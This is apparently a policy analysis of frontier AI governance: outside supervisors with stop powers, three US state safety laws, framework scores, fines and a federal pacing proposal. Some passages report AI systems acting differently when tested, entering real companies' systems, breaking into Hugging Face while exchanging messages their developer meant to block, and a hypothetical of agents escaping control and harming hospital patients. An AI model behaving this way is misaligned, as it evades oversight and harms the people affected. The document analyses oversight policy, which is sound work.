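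He rates Anthropic highly on rules. It published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and two rivals adopted similar frameworks within months. He also thinks it has explained its decisions clearly, for example when it withheld its Mythos model from general release. He finds it exposed on monitoring. Companies often hide their failures, and in scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew well before outsiders did. Anthropic's prospectus describes some newer difficulties. The company's models have behaved differently when they detected a test, its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment, and it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

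Gadinis also argues that Anthropic has a commercial reason to fix this. Banks, insurers and drug companies buy Claude largely because they trust it, so Anthropic could lose its best customers over a hidden failure. That is a better incentive than most companies have, although the fear of losing customers' trust may also tempt a company to keep quiet about its failures.

His history of scandals fits AI companies only in part, because in those scandals somebody inside knew the truth. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had entered real companies' systems. Anthropic apparently had not noticed them before. An evaluator therefore has to discover facts the company doesn't know, as well as report facts it would prefer to hide.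 To do that, METR needs direct access to raw data and enough people to read it.

### A supervisor who could stop a model

Gadinis asks mainly for better monitoring. Rosenbacke and colleagues, in the October 2026 paper "Who Can Say No?", want somebody outside the company to have the power to act on it. They would put three questions to every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI:

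1. Who inside can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
3. What if AI systems develop their successors too quickly for people to check the results?

An acceptable answer must name a person, give a date and a number that someone else can measure, and describe a stop that someone has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything may say so. Three measures would make such answers possible.

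A named person would be responsible for each important decision, including those made long before release, such as classing an incident as minor. The company would record beforehand who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. The public would see a summary, and a supervisor would read the full record, including the names of the objectors. If someone overrode a warning and harm followed, that person could not attribute the decision to a committee. A later review would judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, not just whether it turned out badly.

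The supervisor would be a team inside the company, paid from a fund that all participating companies contribute to. Concerns would go to a senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could halt any action on a short published list, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive.

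Companies would also publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The check would have a scope fixed in advance, so that it could end. Each company would state which checks it must finish before taking the next step.

METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. If a company produces a new generation every eight months, a sixteen-week review ends about halfway to the next one. If development doubles in speed, the same review ends just as the next generation arrives, too late for any warning to affect how the company built it.

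Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish for now, which one company can do alone without slowing down. The power to stop models would come later through a contract and take effect only once enough companies had signed. They expect this power would eventually need a law, because a company facing an expensive stop could leave the contract or move its work elsewhere.

### How well the proposal is supported

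The paper's main evidence is a list of fifty older mechanisms, from Roman tribunes to the brake that stops a train when its driver lets go. Rosenbacke and colleagues chose them as illustrations and say the examples do not prove that the same arrangements would work for AI. The list shows that many societies have found independent checks useful, but it can't show how often such checks fail, because nobody has counted the cases in which a similar rule made no difference.

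Some of the examples are discouraging. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers over the bank, but never the strongest ones, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The paper's best precedent for starting without a law is the nineteenth-century New York clearing house, which examined its member banks and could suspend or expel them. Expulsion was a serious penalty because banks needed the clearing house to do business. Anthropic doesn't need METR to do business, so a contract would have to create a comparable penalty.

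The criticism of current evaluators is partly out of date. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's plan lacked independent funding, powers that escalate in steps, and the authority to act. METR says it took no payment from Anthropic, so the funding complaint is weaker than they suggest. The other two complaints still hold. They also wrote that no laboratory had described who outside the company could stop anything. Whether that is true depends on whether the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee counts as outside the company.

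They don't show that companies would gain by going first. They argue that hospitals and banks will prefer a supplier whose decisions they can defend, but cite no customer that has chosen a model for this reason and concede that the first company may gain nothing if buyers don't ask. Three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends, an interest they disclose.

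The proposal also doesn't settle who would check the supervisor. A supervisor who never stopped a model would be useless, but stopping too many safe ones could do the damage that Fried and Reiter fear from mission guardians. The paper suggests fixed terms, a fast right of appeal, and published reasons for every override, and accepts that there is "no last checker". These rules are sensible, but no AI company has tried them with an outsider who can stop a model.

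Anthropic and OpenAI could take some of these measures without help from others. They could name the owner of each release decision and publish their two times as soon as next week. They have less reason to give an outsider the power to halt a model while their rivals remain free to continue. A legal duty would avoid that problem because a company can't withdraw from it, as it could from an agreement with METR. Illinois has taken a step in this direction by requiring large developers to have independent audits from 2028.

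## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws on frontier AI. California passed the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 reuse much of its wording. SB 315 is the newest of the three and contains Illinois's audit requirement. All three laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and let the state fine developers that break their own published rules.

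New York's law was stricter at first. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the same law firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's. She signed the final version, which does not require an audit, on 27 March 2026.

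Illinois then passed a bill requiring independent audits of frontier developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, making Illinois the first state with such a requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

### Which companies the laws cover

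All three laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anthropic and OpenAI easily passed that threshold in 2025. Google DeepMind counts as large because of its parent company's revenue.

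The threshold depends on sales, so a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold little would not count as large. It would not need a safety framework, but it would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model it released.

The table compares the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

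| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient of the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
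| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Statement of ownership | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

A framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could be dangerous, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models from theft. The company must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. The company may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why.

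Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. Models can do harm before release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

### One incident under all three laws

Suppose that in 2027 a large developer is using AI agents for its own research. The agents escape its control and break into a hospital's network, where they shut down equipment and injure two patients. At 9 am on Monday 1 March, the developer's engineers find logs that point to their agents. They can't rule out further attacks. On Friday they finish an investigation that confirms the agents were responsible.

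All three laws treat a loss of control that injures someone as a critical safety incident, so the company has to report it.

| Deadline | Recipient | Required by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 am | Police or another suitable authority, because more people are in imminent danger | All three |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 am | New York's AI office | New York |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 am | Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | Illinois |
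| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | California |

New York's 72 hours run from a "determination" that an incident occurred or from facts that support a reasonable belief that it did, so the company could argue that it had until the following Monday. Illinois's law includes only the reasonable-belief trigger. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, so if the company dated its discovery to Friday, it would have until 20 March.

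None of the three laws requires anyone to tell the public about an incident. All three exempt incident reports from public records requests, although officials may share them with other parts of government. Each state will publish anonymised totals once a year. California's and New York's would be due in January 2028, ten months after the attack, and Illinois's in January 2029. People would probably hear about the attack sooner from the hospital, as they did from Hugging Face. The company could refuse to comment, but it could not make a materially misleading statement about the danger.

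None of the three laws lets an official order a company to stop training or withdraw a model. New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. An attorney general who wanted to stop a company would have to go to court under some other law, as California's did against OpenAI in November 2026. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee could also order a halt.

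The real attack on Hugging Face might not have counted as a critical safety incident, because no injuries are publicly known. It would probably have qualified only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The agents did exchange messages that OpenAI had meant to prevent, but its lawyers could dispute whether that was deception. These definitions may also not have required OpenAI to report most of the 80 or more cases in which California alleges the company lost control of its agents.

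### What the laws say about internal governance

The laws set few requirements for how a company makes decisions. In its framework, a company must describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure it follows its own rules, and how it reviews risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively itself. A company could satisfy this requirement by writing that its chief executive decides alone after reading a summary, as long as that was true.

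No state requires a company to name the officer responsible for safety. New York and Illinois ask for contacts who can answer officials' questions, but these could be junior lawyers. Illinois also requires auditors to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the company's safety rules, so an auditor could report that the officer in charge of safety has no power to delay a model. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, but the law sets no penalty for a poor assessment.

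Auditors in Illinois will have a legal right to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. METR has no such right at Anthropic. The company can require the auditors to read the material on its premises and can restrict their notes. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the company chooses its auditor and can choose a different one the next year. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed its own framework and the law's other publication rules, so a company that promises little can pass easily.

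The ownership statements come closest to showing who controls a company. A private developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent, which at OpenAI would include the Foundation and Microsoft. A publicly traded company must name only those who own at least 50 percent. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk each own less than half of their companies' stock, so neither would appear unless the states also count votes. The holder of Anthropic's Class F share would also appear only if votes count. Investors can already find these facts in securities filings, so the omission does little harm.

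The three laws do not regulate who elects the directors, how many directors must be independent, whether founders may hold a majority of the votes, or who can remove the chief executive. SpaceX can comply with all three even though its board cannot dismiss Musk without his consent. One likely reason for the omission is that American courts generally decide disputes about a company's directors under the law of the state where it is incorporated, which for most of these companies is Delaware or Texas.

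### How twelve safety frameworks scored

The laws mostly hold companies to their own frameworks, so a lot depends on what those frameworks promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assesses the twelve frameworks that companies published after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. The team works at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

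They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers gave the first scores and two others checked them for consistency.

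| Company | Overall | Governance | Rules for go/no-go decisions | Executive risk officer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 75% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 24% | 38% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 75% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 75% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | at least 50% | 0% |
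| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | – | 0% |

The last two columns are part of the governance score. Most companies explain how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but few appoint a senior person whose job is to challenge that decision. Anthropic scored well for its Responsible Scaling Officer, though Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether he makes the decisions or checks them. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

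A framework that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 75 percent on governance, compared with a median of 20 percent. Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying one another, without waiting for new research.

The scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct. xAI, for example, had promised to share its test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, so Anthropic's score of 34 percent does not mean that it does a third of what safety requires. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason to treat G42's high score with caution.

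The governance score also does not measure who holds power. xAI scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, although Musk controls SpaceX more tightly than anyone controls Alphabet.

The study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The old version said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival built a dangerous model without equivalent ones. Anthropic now needs approval from its board and the trust to rely heavily on that kind of argument. OpenAI promised a revision of its framework in August 2026. xAI removed specific danger thresholds from its draft framework before adopting the final version in August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft's limits. SB 53 would now require xAI to justify such a change to its published framework, but would not prevent it.

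### Whether the fines deter

The fines are tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue. The table shows how long each company takes to bring in revenue equal to one fine, using figures from July to September 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company | Revenue | Time to earn $1 million | Time to earn $3 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company just over the threshold | $500m a year | 18 hours | 2.2 days |
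| OpenAI | $10bn a quarter | 13 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Anthropic | $17bn a quarter | 8 minutes | 23 minutes |

The states could fine a company for several violations at once, but about 57 fines of $3 million would equal 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter.

Small fines may be enough when a duty is easy to meet. Reporting an incident takes little work, and a company caught hiding one could face a public lawsuit and lose customers such as banks. The fines are a much weaker deterrent when following the framework means delaying a model. Anthropic earns about $185 million a day. If a new model added a tenth to that, a single day's delay would cost the company six times the largest fine.

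The fines also give companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Customers and journalists can criticise a weak framework once it is published, but the laws set few minimum standards for what companies must promise.

New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January 2027. In California, the suit against OpenAI relies on older, broader laws that let the state seek much more than a $1 million fine.

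### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation, days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. A president can direct federal agencies to oppose state laws, but only Congress or the courts can set them aside. New York still completed its law after the order, and Illinois passed a new one with Republican votes.

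Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all of them. That weakens one common argument for overriding state laws, that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. The laws still differ, though. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's law.

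The states have also prepared for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York may let a company follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of their own if it is equally strict. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if that substitute also requires equivalent audits.

Congress could set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which would override stricter state laws. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, expects the debate to move towards a floor. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must still survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Londono hopes the threat of a veto will produce a modest compromise.

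### Dario Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed a stronger federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block a risky training run, a power that none of the three state laws provides. A company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

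Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who shaped the administration's hands-off approach to AI, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that companies bend regulation to serve themselves, often by keeping out competitors. Amodei had expected this, and wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had already drawn the same accusation.

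Sacks has a reasonable case. A large company can afford testing and resident evaluators more easily than a small one. If the rules cost $50 million a year, that would be 10 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Officials who had to judge whether a training run was too risky would also depend on experts from the leading companies.

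Sacks had made a simpler point in September, when he replied to Amodei's first essay with "go ahead, you guys are the frontier" (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) takes up the argument that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. Anthropic could have adopted the 60-day wait on its own, but it chose 14 days.

Amodei can answer that the gap between 14 and 60 days is the reason for a law. A company that waits alone loses ground to rivals that don't, so it will keep its wait short. Companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and Saunders notes that the laboratories had asked Congress for a bill on this. Sacks is therefore right about a company acting alone, but not about several acting together.

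The waiting period is also an odd way to protect a market leader. If it applies only to models that advance the frontier, as in Anthropic's version, the leader has to wait while its followers catch up. The accusation of regulatory capture fits the costly testing requirements better, and Congress could reduce that problem by exempting small companies, as the states did. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. Investors may have thought the plan would hurt rivals more than Anthropic, or that Congress wouldn't pass it.

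In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticised the first essay on different grounds. He agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change companies' incentives, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself, least of all under the head of the company that is winning. The November plan partly meets his objection by giving the government the power to block training, although one of the regulated companies still wrote the first draft.

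Other critics think the plan asks too little of Anthropic. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself. Over those six generations, Anthropic's voluntary waits would add 12 weeks, while the proposed legal waits would add 12 to 18 months.
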